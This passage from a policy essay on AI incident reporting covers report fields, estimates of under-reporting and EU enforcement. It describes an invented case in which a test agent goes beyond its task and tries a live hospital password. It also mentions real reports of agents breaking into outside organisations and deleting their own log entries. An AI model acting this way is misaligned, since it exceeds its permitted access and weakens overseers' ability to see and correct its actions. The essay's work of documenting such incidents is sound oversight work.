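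| Evidence | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Optional | Through the system's and model's published "cards" | Exact version in every report |
| Prompts and tool calls | No field | No field | Redacted extracts in the report, complete logs kept for investigators |
| Permissions | No field | No field | Access requirements in the report, details of how the agent got access kept |
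| Severity and harm | Mandatory | Detailed | Not the focus |
| Safeguards already in place | No field | Yes | Partly, through system documents |
| Repeating the event | Optional steps | No field | Settings in the report, access to the model if serious |

The OECD designed its form so that anyone could fill it in, including a patient who has no tool calls to submit. Someone could attach logs as supporting material, but the OECD doesn't ask for them. CSET asks for more technical detail, such as a model card, but this wouldn't help much here. A model card describes a model's design, intended use and test results, while the analyst needs to know what one copy of the model did during the incident. Ezell and colleagues ask for the evidence the analyst needs but say little about who might have been hurt.

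The lists are fairly compatible. A host body could use the OECD's fields as a cover sheet for everyone, add CSET's questions about severity and safeguards, and give developers an evidence sheet based on the third list. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt their form, for example by making more fields mandatory. American officials haven't settled the matter, since NIST still lists evidence collection as future work.

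### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include its task, its tools and the information it encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person. In this case, the software's failure to block outside addresses was a system factor, and the live password in the folder was a contextual factor. The agent made a cognitive error when it decided to use the real system because the copy was broken.

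These groups have no separate place for the company's own habits. Nobody at the developer had checked the supplier's files, because each team thought another team did it. CSET's list has room for this under "weak governance". Engineers will admit such things more readily in what CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) calls a "blameless post-mortem", a review that looks for causes without looking for culprits. (CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.)

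The analyst then lists what had to be true for the agent to change live orders: the copy had failed, the password was readable, the network was open, and the password still worked. The first three were true, but by luck the password had stopped working.

To compare the repairs, the developer repeats the night 200 times under each of three conditions, using a dummy in place of the live system. With the original set-up, the agent tries to log in 41 times. With an added instruction to contact no other system, it tries 6 times. With the password removed, it never tries. The instruction helps, but removing the password is clearly the better repair. 200 runs without an attempt can't rule out a rare one, but a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the rate of attempts at 3 divided by the number of runs, or 1.5 per cent here.

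### The completed report

Six weeks after the event, the file looks like this. Every detail is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Near miss, found by an engineer 7 hours afterwards |
| Model | Model R, test build 4.1.7, default settings |
| Instruction | "Clear duplicate orders in the practice system"; no mention of other systems |
| Tools and permissions | File reader, command line, open internet access; the live account could create and delete orders |
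| Sequence | 02:14 copy fails; 02:16 agent lists folder; 02:17 opens settings file; 02:18 and 02:19 logins refused |
| What prevented harm | The hospital had changed the password four days earlier, for unrelated reasons |
| Potential severity | High: missed or delayed medicines across one hospital |
| Causes | Live password in supplier's file; no network block; agent went beyond its task; nobody responsible for checking supplied files |
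| Tests | Login attempts in 41 of 200 runs, 6 with a stricter instruction, none without the password |
| Evidence kept | Full prompts, tool calls, reasoning and model build, until March 2029 |
| People told | Hospital on 2 March, supplier on 3 March |
| Repairs | Passwords removed (test manager, 5 March); network block (security lead, 31 March); check of all supplied files (test manager, 30 April) |
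| Sharing | Alert approved; full account only after the host body removes identifying details |

The extracts contain no patient data because the agent never got in. If it had, the developer would have to redact the logs before sending them and keep the originals for an investigator. The 2029 date matters because a later investigator may want to repeat the runs, which requires the model as well as the logs.

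### Hiding one company among six

The analyst now deletes the names of the developer, the hospital and the supplier. In aviation, deleting names usually protects the reporter because thousands of pilots fly similar routes. But if only six companies could have run this test, mentioning a hospital in the published account might narrow the list to three, and mentioning pharmacy orders as well might identify the company.

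A host body usually learns that it has failed to hide a company's identity when a competitor or journalist names the company. It can check before publication by showing the draft to several people who know the industry but not the case, and asking them to guess the company. One correct guess proves little, because if there are six plausible companies, a random guess is right one time in six. If most of them guess correctly, the draft needs more work.

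Every remedy makes the account less useful.

| Remedy | How it protects the company | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove more detail | More companies fit the description | Readers can't tell whether the fault could affect them |
| Delay publication by six months | The timing no longer points to one company's test | Others may repeat the mistake in the meantime |
| Pool reports from three companies | Nobody can tell which event happened where | A long wait, and causes that blur together |
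| Send it only to other developers | Fewer people see it | Hospitals and the public learn nothing, and competitors are the best guessers |

Pooling similar reports is particularly slow in a small industry. If they arrive every two months, the third comes about four months after the first. Pooling three reports also protects the contributors' identities less than it seems to. In an industry of six companies, each contributor can recognise its own case and knows that the other two came from the remaining five companies.

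It is better to publish the instruction quickly and the full account later. Within a week, the host body could tell every developer that an agent had used a live password when its practice system failed, and advise them to search their test folders, including files from suppliers, for live passwords. The alert would not reveal which of the six companies had prompted it. The pooled account, with the causes and test results, can follow in the autumn.

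This doesn't work if the supplier's name is the most useful fact, as it would have been with Irregular's misconfigured tests. Naming a supplier that has only three customers narrows the reporter down to those three. But the host body can ask the supplier, without saying who complained, to write to its own customers. If the supplier refuses, the host body has to either issue a vague alert or get the developer's consent to a specific one. So it should promise developers only that it won't reveal their names, and say plainly that others may guess who they are.

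### Replies, repairs and the engineer

Vague alerts are easy to ignore. Developers already know not to leave passwords exposed, so they may not read an alert that says little more. The host body should send each alert to a named person at each company and ask for one of three answers: we searched and found live passwords, we searched and found none, or we haven't searched. No reply, or one that arrives within two minutes, suggests that the company hasn't searched properly. The worst sign is a repeat of the incident at a company that received the alert. Sending fewer alerts helps, since people stop opening them if most don't apply to their company.

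The host body also needs to check the original developer's repairs. CoSAI recommends giving every action an owner and a deadline and tracking it until complete, so the sample report names a person and a date for each. A completed action may still not work. *AIR* (2026), which tests a system for handling agents' incidents automatically, counts a fault as eradicated only if the new safeguard prevents the same incident in later runs. The developer should therefore repeat its 200 runs on the repaired set-up, and again when it changes the model. A host body without powers can't insist on seeing the results, but it can ask for them after 30 and 90 days and record any failure to reply.

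The engineer who noticed the two logins should hear about all of this, since reporters who hear nothing back tend to stop reporting. Engineers who report only once are a warning sign, although some may have seen nothing else to report. In May the analyst writes to tell the engineer that two other developers searched their test folders after the alert and both found live passwords.

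## Measuring what the reports leave out

In the hypothetical pharmacy near miss, one developer reported a live password in its test files, and two more found live passwords only after the host body asked them to look. From the initial report alone, the host body would have known about only one of the three. To learn how common a failure is, or whether it is becoming more common, a host body has to estimate how many cases go unreported.

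### Fifty reports, then a hundred

A count of incidents mixes three things, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. The number of reports is the product of the three:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Suppose pharmacy agents carry out 1 million tasks in a year and the host body receives 50 reports about them. The next year they carry out 3 million tasks and it receives 100 reports. Reports have doubled, but reports per million tasks have fallen by a third, from 50 to about 33.

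That would be good news if hospitals reported the same share of incidents in both years. Suppose the share was 10 per cent in the first year, so 500 incidents actually occurred. The table gives four versions of the second year, each with 100 reports.

| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 | 10% | 50 | 500 |
| Second year: agents are safer | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 333 |
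| Second year: agents are much safer and staff report more | 500 | 20% | 100 | 167 |
| Second year: agents are no safer and staff report less | 1,500 | 6.7% | 100 | 500 |
| Second year: agents are twice as dangerous and staff report much less | 3,000 | 3.3% | 100 | 1,000 |

An official who knew only the number of reports and the number of tasks could not tell a real improvement from a decline in reporting. A drop in the share of incidents reported from 10 per cent to just under 7 would produce the whole apparent improvement, and a longer form or a well-publicised lawsuit might cause a drop of that size.

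Researchers can sometimes estimate harm and use without relying on reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* does so from OpenAI's published statistics and estimates of chatbot use. It estimates that people in the US sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two-thirds, even though the rate fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. Both figures are needed to see whether safeguards are improving and how many conversations still go wrong.

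These estimates are rough. They assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers' simulation gave only a 59 per cent chance that use had grown while the rate of harm had fallen.

### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA had the same difficulty with ASRS, its aviation reporting system. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody knows what share of events they cover, and that share can change suddenly. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009) describes how reports of pilots using the wrong runway rose sharply in 2006 after a fatal crash in Kentucky, in which the pilots had tried to take off from a runway too short for their aircraft. The crash probably made pilots more willing to report that mistake. Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021) quotes Billings, who designed ASRS and thought its value lay in the stories pilots told and "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting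 adverse events".

In 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal air accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. Fatal accidents were already rare, so to track progress, officials needed rates for the smaller events that come before them. NASA began work on the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, a survey that would ask randomly chosen pilots what had happened on their flights.

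NASA's contractor, Battelle, first tested the questions on about 600 airline pilots. A postal questionnaire cost $67 per completed response, and 70 per cent of pilots returned it. Telephone interviews cost $85, but 81 per cent of pilots took part and they answered every question, so NASA chose the telephone. Interviewers asked how many flights and hours each pilot had flown in the past 60 days. The hours provided a measure of how much pilots flew, which ASRS lacked. Interviewers also asked how many times the pilot had experienced each of a long list of events, such as a bird strike or an engine failure.

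The researchers wanted to be able to detect a 20 per cent change in a year. They calculated that 8,000 interviews a year would be enough for about half of the main safety questions. A statistician who had worked with the team estimated that the rarest events, such as the failure of every engine, would require about 40,000 pilots.

Between April 2001 and December 2004, interviewers spoke to about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 general aviation pilots. The project cost $11.2 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008). NASA had also planned to survey air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants but never did.

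The public learned of the results through a leak. *NASA Mum, But Airline Mishaps More Common*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News in October 2007, quoted an anonymous person familiar with the survey. The person said that bird strikes, runway incursions and near-collisions in the air were at least twice as common in the pilots' answers as in the government's other monitoring systems. FAA officials had heard about the high numbers at a 2003 briefing and had doubted NASA's method.

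The news agency had spent 14 months trying to get the data under the Freedom of Information Act. In its final refusal, NASA said releasing the data could affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of, the air carriers" whose pilots had taken part. It also cited the pilots' confidentiality, although the survey had not recorded their names or airlines. Shortly before the story appeared, NASA told Battelle to return the data and delete its copies.

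Congress called a hearing within days. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said he regretted any impression that the agency had put commercial interests ahead of safety, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *NASA to Release Pilot Survey; Hall Urges Balance of Transparency, Confidentiality* (2007). He promised to publish the data once NASA had removed anything that might identify a pilot, and NASA published a redacted version on 31 December.

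### Was the survey right?

GAO later called the project a "successful proof of concept" but found problems with the sample. NASA had drawn names from the FAA's public register of pilots, partly to stay independent of the regulator. Pilots could opt out of that register, and NASA then filtered it for those likely to work for airlines. This left about 36,000 names, compared with a total of roughly 100,000 airline pilots. Captains and pilots of the largest aircraft were over-represented.

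The claim that events were twice as common as the government thought may also reflect double counting. Two pilots in the same cockpit could both tell interviewers about the same bird strike. To protect the pilots, the questionnaire did not ask for the date or the aircraft, so analysts could not match the two answers. Double counting does not distort an estimate of how often a pilot experiences a bird strike, but it inflates a count of bird strikes. An airliner normally has at least two pilots, so a comparison that ignored the overlap could show twice as many events even if none had gone unreported. The leaked figure is therefore a reason to suspect under-reporting, but a poor guide to its size.

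The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) was harsher. Working from the redacted data, its committee found many of the event counts implausibly large and found that pilots had often rounded their answers. It advised against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. It thought more careful checking during interviews and asking pilots to consult their logbooks would have prevented some of the errors.

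NASA had set up working groups of aviation experts to check the results, but the groups never saw the raw data and disbanded without agreeing on its value. If NASA had released the data, outside statisticians might have spotted the implausible answers in 2002, when there was still time to change the interviews. Withholding it may also have made the survey's results look more alarming than they were.

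A host body for AI could copy the survey without legal powers. It might ask engineers how many agent runs they had reviewed in the past 60 days, and in how many the agent had used a password that nobody gave it. But there is no public register of AI engineers, so the host body would need staff lists from their employers. Several engineers might also describe the same run, and frontier developers employ too few engineers for the survey to measure rare events. It would work best for common near misses, which people are also least likely to write up.

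### Estimating incidents that are on no list

If two organisations collect reports separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals.

Suppose that developers have reported 40 incidents to the host body (list A) and that hospitals and other customers have reported 30 (list B). Twelve incidents appear on both. List B therefore contains 12 of the 40 incidents on list A, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of all the incidents that happened, its 30 entries imply a total of 100:

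total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists have 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents between them, which leaves 42 on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on list A is as likely as any other to be on list B. Press attention breaks this assumption. When an incident is in the news, the developer finds it hard to stay quiet and customers realise that what they saw was worth reporting, so the incident tends to end up on both lists. The following example has the same counts of 40, 30 and 12, but 140 incidents actually happened.

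| | Incidents | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Not in the news | 120 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

An analyst who used only the bottom row would still arrive at 100 and miss 40 incidents, because the famous cases inflate the overlap and make the lists look more complete than they are. An analyst who knows which incidents were in the news can correct this by doing the calculation separately for each group. The two estimates are 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 and 24 × 20 / 4 = 120, which add up to the correct total of 140.

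Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the analyst misses four of the 12 matching pairs, perhaps because a hospital and a developer call the same agent by different names, the overlap shrinks to eight and the estimate rises to 150. The estimate also rises if companies skip reporting to one body because they have already reported to another.

The method can fail badly when two lists share a weakness. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested it on the logs of AI agents, with a separate ledger providing the true number of actions. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and an outage made two logs lose records at the same time. With only those two logs, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low.

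Theodoro then added a different kind of evidence, a record of the state the agents had left the system in. With it, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs spoiled by technical faults count as failures. In related tests, an assumption could fail without any sign in the results, so an analyst has to check beforehand how each list was made.

More elaborate versions of the method can use several lists and account for differences between groups. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses one to estimate deaths at sea in incidents that no reporting system recorded.

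### What the AI databases miss

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that in 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. The OECD's total is larger partly because its software groups news stories in four-day windows, so an article about a lawsuit months after an event may create a second entry for that event. When the researchers searched the monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

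The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and has fewer duplicates, but its contents depend on what a small group of people happen to read. Just 123 named contributors had sent 84 per cent of its 5,866 submissions. General articles distort the case counts here too. The same search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Three of the 12 were general articles, and two of those accounted for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 cases that the search counted for 2025. One of the two was about OpenAI's own statistics.

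An incident must pass six steps to enter either database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone else. The database's maintainers must then find the story and decide that it fits their definition. If 70 per cent of the incidents reaching each step passed it, only about 12 per cent of all incidents would enter the database.

Some incidents are much more likely to be recorded than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and that nearly all the articles are in English. The databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6 per cent of the AI Incident Database's entries in the data behind *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025),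 which recommends regular audits to catch misclassified incidents. Big companies have more users who could be harmed, so part of their large share may reflect a higher number of actual incidents.

Harms that develop slowly are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents from three public collections, all involving children, and none included a child's own account. A child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a journalist can report, so such cases are probably more common than the collections suggest. For such harms, surveys and company data are a better source than incident reports.

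Trends over time are no more reliable, because these biases change, whereas a constant bias would largely cancel out in a comparison between two years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but fewer failures are reported as AI becomes routine and each one becomes less newsworthy. The paper suggests that the second effect is larger. Companies' own disclosures have a different bias, because those that spend more on detection find more to disclose. In 2026, for example, Anthropic found a fourth break-in by searching records it had overlooked the first time.

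The two-list method can't produce a reliable estimate from these two databases. Both depend on the news, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low, and duplicates and different definitions would distort it further. It would be better to compare either one with a list that doesn't rely on news reports, such as hospitals' records of faults in their software. The databases remain useful for examples and for showing that a kind of harm has happened at least once.

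### Crashes that companies must report

A legal duty to report doesn't remove these problems, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has found. In 2021 it ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles or involving cars with driver assistance, which can steer and control their speed while a person remains responsible.

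NHTSA sets different reporting thresholds for self-driving vehicles and driver assistance. It requires a report about a self-driving vehicle if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash caused an injury or certain property damage. With driver assistance, the crash must have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. A scraped bumper could therefore count for a self-driving vehicle but not for driver assistance, so the totals can't show which technology is safer.

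NHTSA warns users that one crash may have several reports, and that some reports are incomplete or unverified. Duplicates are likely when a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator both have to file.

Carmakers also differ in how many crashes they learn about, because some cars automatically send crash data to their makers and others cannot. NHTSA explains that most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and that the maker may not know about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Suppose two makers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. If one maker learns of 90 through its data link and the other hears of 30 from owners, the company with the better equipment will look three times as dangerous. An AI developer that keeps thorough logs would also look unfairly dangerous beside one that doesn't.

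The published totals are not adjusted for distance driven. A fleet with 60 crashes in 30 million miles has two crashes per million miles, while a fleet with 20 crashes in 5 million miles has four. The first fleet would look worse from the totals alone.

NHTSA has also amended the order three times, and it says the latest version took effect in June 2025. Anyone comparing years therefore has to separate changes on the road from changes in the rules. The reports are still useful because investigators can use them to find individual crashes. IIHS (2026), a safety institute funded by insurers, calls the order the only national requirement to report crashes of such vehicles. NHTSA is seeking approval, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, to collect the reports for another three years.

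For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage is the number of tasks they carry out, ideally broken down by what the agents have permission to do. Developers can count tasks automatically but may consider the figures commercially sensitive. They might agree to give a range, though a wide one makes the incident rate almost useless. If a developer reports 20 incidents in 1 million to 10 million tasks, the rate could be from 2 to 20 per million.

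### Checks for a host body

A host body without enforcement powers can do the first two of these by itself, but it needs developers or other employers to cooperate on the rest.

- Publish the number of reports next to the best available figure for use, and mark the date of any change to the form, the definition or the law, as well as any widely reported accident.
- Compare two lists from different kinds of source, after checking that the same publicity does not feed both.
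- Survey a random sample of people who work with AI agents. Ask about specific events over a short period, and settle who will see the answers before the first interview. Approved researchers should be able to examine the raw data under strict confidentiality rules, as they can at the US Census Bureau.
- Audit a random sample of logs. If analysts find four incidents in 10,000 runs out of 1 million, the developer has probably had about 400, although chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 110 to 1,020. A developer that had reported 50 would have some explaining to do. The analysts should also compare the logs with the state of the systems that the agents worked on, because agents have sometimes deleted their own log entries, as Theodoro notes.
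- Plant harmless test events. If a developer secretly adds 20 fake incidents to its logs and its reviewers report 12, they are catching about 60 per cent, and 30 genuine reports would suggest about 50 real incidents. With so few test events the true figure could be anywhere from 37 to 83. The fakes have to be as hard to spot as the real thing, and somebody has to remember to take them out of the statistics.

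## Adding enforcement later without losing the reports

People who report incidents under a promise of no punishment may stop reporting once the host body, or an agency it works with, gains the power to punish. They may also worry about their past reports, since an engineer's frank account of a near miss in 2027 could reach an investigator with new powers in 2029.

The European Union recently made this change. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

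### A year of duties without penalties

In the meantime, the Commission planned to rely on outside scientists to alert it to risky models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). But the Commission did not announce the 60 members of its scientific panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into the year-long enforcement gap, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office, which receives the incident reports, was also small. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there worked on AI safety.

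There seems to be no public count of the incident reports the AI Office received that year. Press coverage gives some idea of what happened after three events, all involving OpenAI's agents.

| Event | Date | Did OpenAI file a report? | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents target RubyGems, an online registry of software packages | May 2026 | No | Independent security researchers, in September |
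| Agents post about 18,000 messages on a German developers' wiki | May 2026 | Accounts conflict | A report published in September |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Yes | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that there was no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. On the wiki incident, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson quoted in The Brussels Times may have meant the Hugging Face report.

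The only event OpenAI is known to have reported was therefore the one its victim had already announced. The earlier model would predict this for a duty with no fine behind it. But the definition of a serious incident was also unclear, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may have read it narrowly, which a fine would not necessarily have changed. Companies may also have filed reports about other events that never became public.

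### The first inquiry

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had to answer. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

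Two days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

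The Commission's questions are the best indication of what was missing. The first requests covered security (including whether models ran in environments they could not break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. By November, more than a year after the duty to report began, the Commission still had to ask the two companies, both among the largest developers, how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

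This supports the view that enforcement powers improve reports. While reporting was unenforceable, the AI Office had to accept whatever companies chose to send. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The August requests also went to dozens of companies, so filing a report was not the only reason OpenAI attracted attention.

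A developer's lawyer could instead conclude that disclosure invites investigation. The inquiry that Euronews described concerned two companies that had publicly disclosed their break-ins and handed over documents, not Google, which said nothing about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked. (Google may have been among the 30 companies that received requests.) But cooperation may have spared some developers a formal request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not write to every developer in August because it was already in close dialogue with some of them.

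*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company with no duty to report its incident may look at the inquiry and keep quiet.

The Commission's first fine will probably influence companies more than its first inquiry. Companies would have more reason to report if that fine punished hiding an event, and less if it relied on facts the Commission learned only from the company's own report. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, would permit either. It allows fines up to five years after the conduct in question and lets the Commission use information it needs to prove an infringement. Anyone who volunteers documents in a proceeding also accepts that the accused company's outside lawyers and experts may see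 them under confidentiality terms.

### Fines for silence and penalties for the event

The earlier reporting model did not include a penalty for the event itself. Call that penalty *P*, and suppose the regulator imposes it whenever it learns of the event. A company that reports is then certain to pay *P*, while one that stays silent pays only if outsiders discover the event, which has probability *q*. The company does better by reporting when

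*B* + *q*(*F* + *R* + *P*) > *C* + *P*.

The penalty therefore adds (1 − *q*)*P* to the net cost of reporting. The table uses the company from the earlier example (*B* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1, *R* = 20), after legal protection has cut *C* to 2. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Powers | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2 | Report |
| A fine of 5 for silence | 3 | 2 | Report |
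| A penalty of 10 for the event | 3.5 | 12 | Silence |
| A penalty of 10 for the event, waived for companies that report | 3.5 | 2 | Report |

In the third case, the company would report only if the regulator added a fine of more than $85 million for failing to report. The waiver in the last row works like the FAA's. The model overstates the problem if regulators often let minor events go unpunished, but a company deciding whether to file can't count on that.

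### What European aviation regulators may do with a report

Aviation authorities in Europe can fine airlines and suspend pilots' licences, and they still collect reports of mistakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed events that endanger an aircraft, or would if nobody corrected the problem. It also provides for voluntary reports of other safety concerns. Both kinds get the same protection:

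- Authorities may not use a report to assign blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety.
- If a government learns of an unintentional breach only because someone reported it, the government must not bring proceedings over it, although national criminal law still applies.
- If disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin anyway, the authorities may not use the report against its author or the people it mentions.
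- Employers may not punish staff for what they report.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or obvious and serious disregard of risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Aviation authorities and the justice system must also agree in advance how they will cooperate, so that a prosecutor's request does not surprise anyone.

Authorities can protect people from blame and still share what they learn. *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?*, a guide from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that authorities must transfer each report to a common European database within 30 days of receiving it.

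The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that people were submitting more reports, and that the reports were more complete and of better quality, although there had been difficulties applying the rules. This is encouraging, but the Commission was assessing a law it had proposed. The regulation also combined duties to report with protection for reporters, so we can't tell from the increase how much the protection contributed.

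These rules fit an AI company's engineers better than the company itself, because they mainly protect individuals, whereas a frontier developer's incident report comes from the business that the regulator would fine. There is a good case for giving the company less protection than its staff, because it can profit from taking a risk and an engineer usually can't. A legislator could protect engineers in nearly every case, and the company only if it reported promptly and preserved its logs.

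### Two channels

Limits on how a regulator uses reports require companies to trust it not to act on what it has read. A two-channel design requires less trust, because companies must report serious harm to a regulator but send confidential reports of near misses to a separate body that cannot punish them. American nuclear operators likewise report to both the NRC and INPO. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a related mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

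In the pharmacy case, the seller would tell the confidential body about the first night, when the technician stopped the agent. It would tell the regulator about the deleted orders and the patient's delayed treatment. The regulator would want to see the first report, because it shows that the seller knew about the danger a week before the patient suffered. If the regulator could get it, sellers would stop reporting near misses. But if the regulator never learned about the first night, a seller could ignore a warning and the resulting harm would look like bad luck.

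The mandatory form can solve this by including a question about earlier events of the same kind, as the NRC's does. The seller would then have to disclose the first night on the form, and the regulator could ask for the original logs. The earlier report, with the engineers' opinions about what they should have done, would stay confidential. A seller that lied on the form would face a penalty for lying rather than for having reported a near miss.

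Making near misses reportable by law, as GovAI recommends, doesn't have to end this separation. Offshore oil companies already send mandatory equipment reports to a body other than the regulator. The EU could similarly leave serious incidents with the AI Office and send near misses to another body. Two bodies need two sets of experts, though, and a developer may classify a borderline event as a near miss to keep it from the regulator. The confidential body should therefore be able to tell a company that an event belongs with the regulator and set a deadline for reporting it there.

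### A sequence for legislators

Suppose a voluntary host body opens in 2027 and legislators decide in 2028 to create a regulator, which will start work in January 2029.

The law should first specify which old reports stay protected. The simplest rule is that no official may use a report filed before January 2029, or anything derived from it, against its author or the company. Officials could still pursue the same event if they learned about it independently, and the host body's dated receipts would help settle disputes about whether the report or the officials' knowledge came first. The protection must last at least as long as the regulator can impose fines. Under the EU's five-year limit, for example, a company could face a fine in 2033 for something it did in 2028, or later if the conduct continued.

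Companies may rush to file before the deadline. That is useful if they are clearing a backlog, but the rule is failing if they send two vague sentences about every doubtful event to secure immunity. To prevent this, the law could require enough detail for an analyst to understand what happened. It would be a more serious sign of failure if companies asked to withdraw old reports, or if a regulator opened a case that closely followed a confidential report and could not show where its evidence came from.

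The next step is to separate the staff. Analysts who read confidential reports should have their own managers and files, and should not move straight into enforcement. There is a precedent in the EU's rules for outside experts who evaluate AI models, under which the Commission considers whether an expert has had a contract with the developer in the previous 12 months. An analyst could wait a similar period before joining the regulator. Separation is hard for a small agency to staff. If the AI Office assigned ten of its 40 safety staff to a confidential channel, it would have a quarter fewer people for everything else. Separation has failed if access records show enforcement staff opening confidential files, or if engineers who used to return analysts' calls start referring the analysts to lawyers.

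Penalties for concealing an incident should come before penalties for causing one. During 2029 the regulator could fine companies for hiding a serious incident, filing a false report or destroying logs, and could order them to fix dangerous faults. Penalties for causing an incident could follow in 2031, with a waiver for companies that report promptly and completely, unless they acted deliberately or ignored a known danger.

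Some people would object to the wait. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises, calls on the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of its powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. The case for speed is strongest where a model is still dangerous, but the regulator can order a fix or a suspension, so a fine for a past event can wait without leaving anyone exposed to the fault. Victims could still sue in the meantime.

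If outsiders keep revealing serious incidents that companies knew about and did not report, as the researchers did with RubyGems, the fines for not reporting are too small or the chance of discovery is too low. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would raise that chance considerably. Many trivial reports would suggest that the definition of a reportable incident is too vague. Once penalties for the incidents themselves begin, the warning sign is a drop in reports of incidents that nobody outside the company knew about, because companies can still hide those.

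Officials can notice such a drop only if they have counted reports from the start. The host body should publish quarterly totals for at least a year before the regulator opens, and both bodies should keep publishing them afterwards. The totals should separate near misses from serious incidents, and events that were already public from those that were not. The EU does not seem to have a public baseline of this kind, which makes it hard to tell whether its inquiry has encouraged or discouraged reporting.

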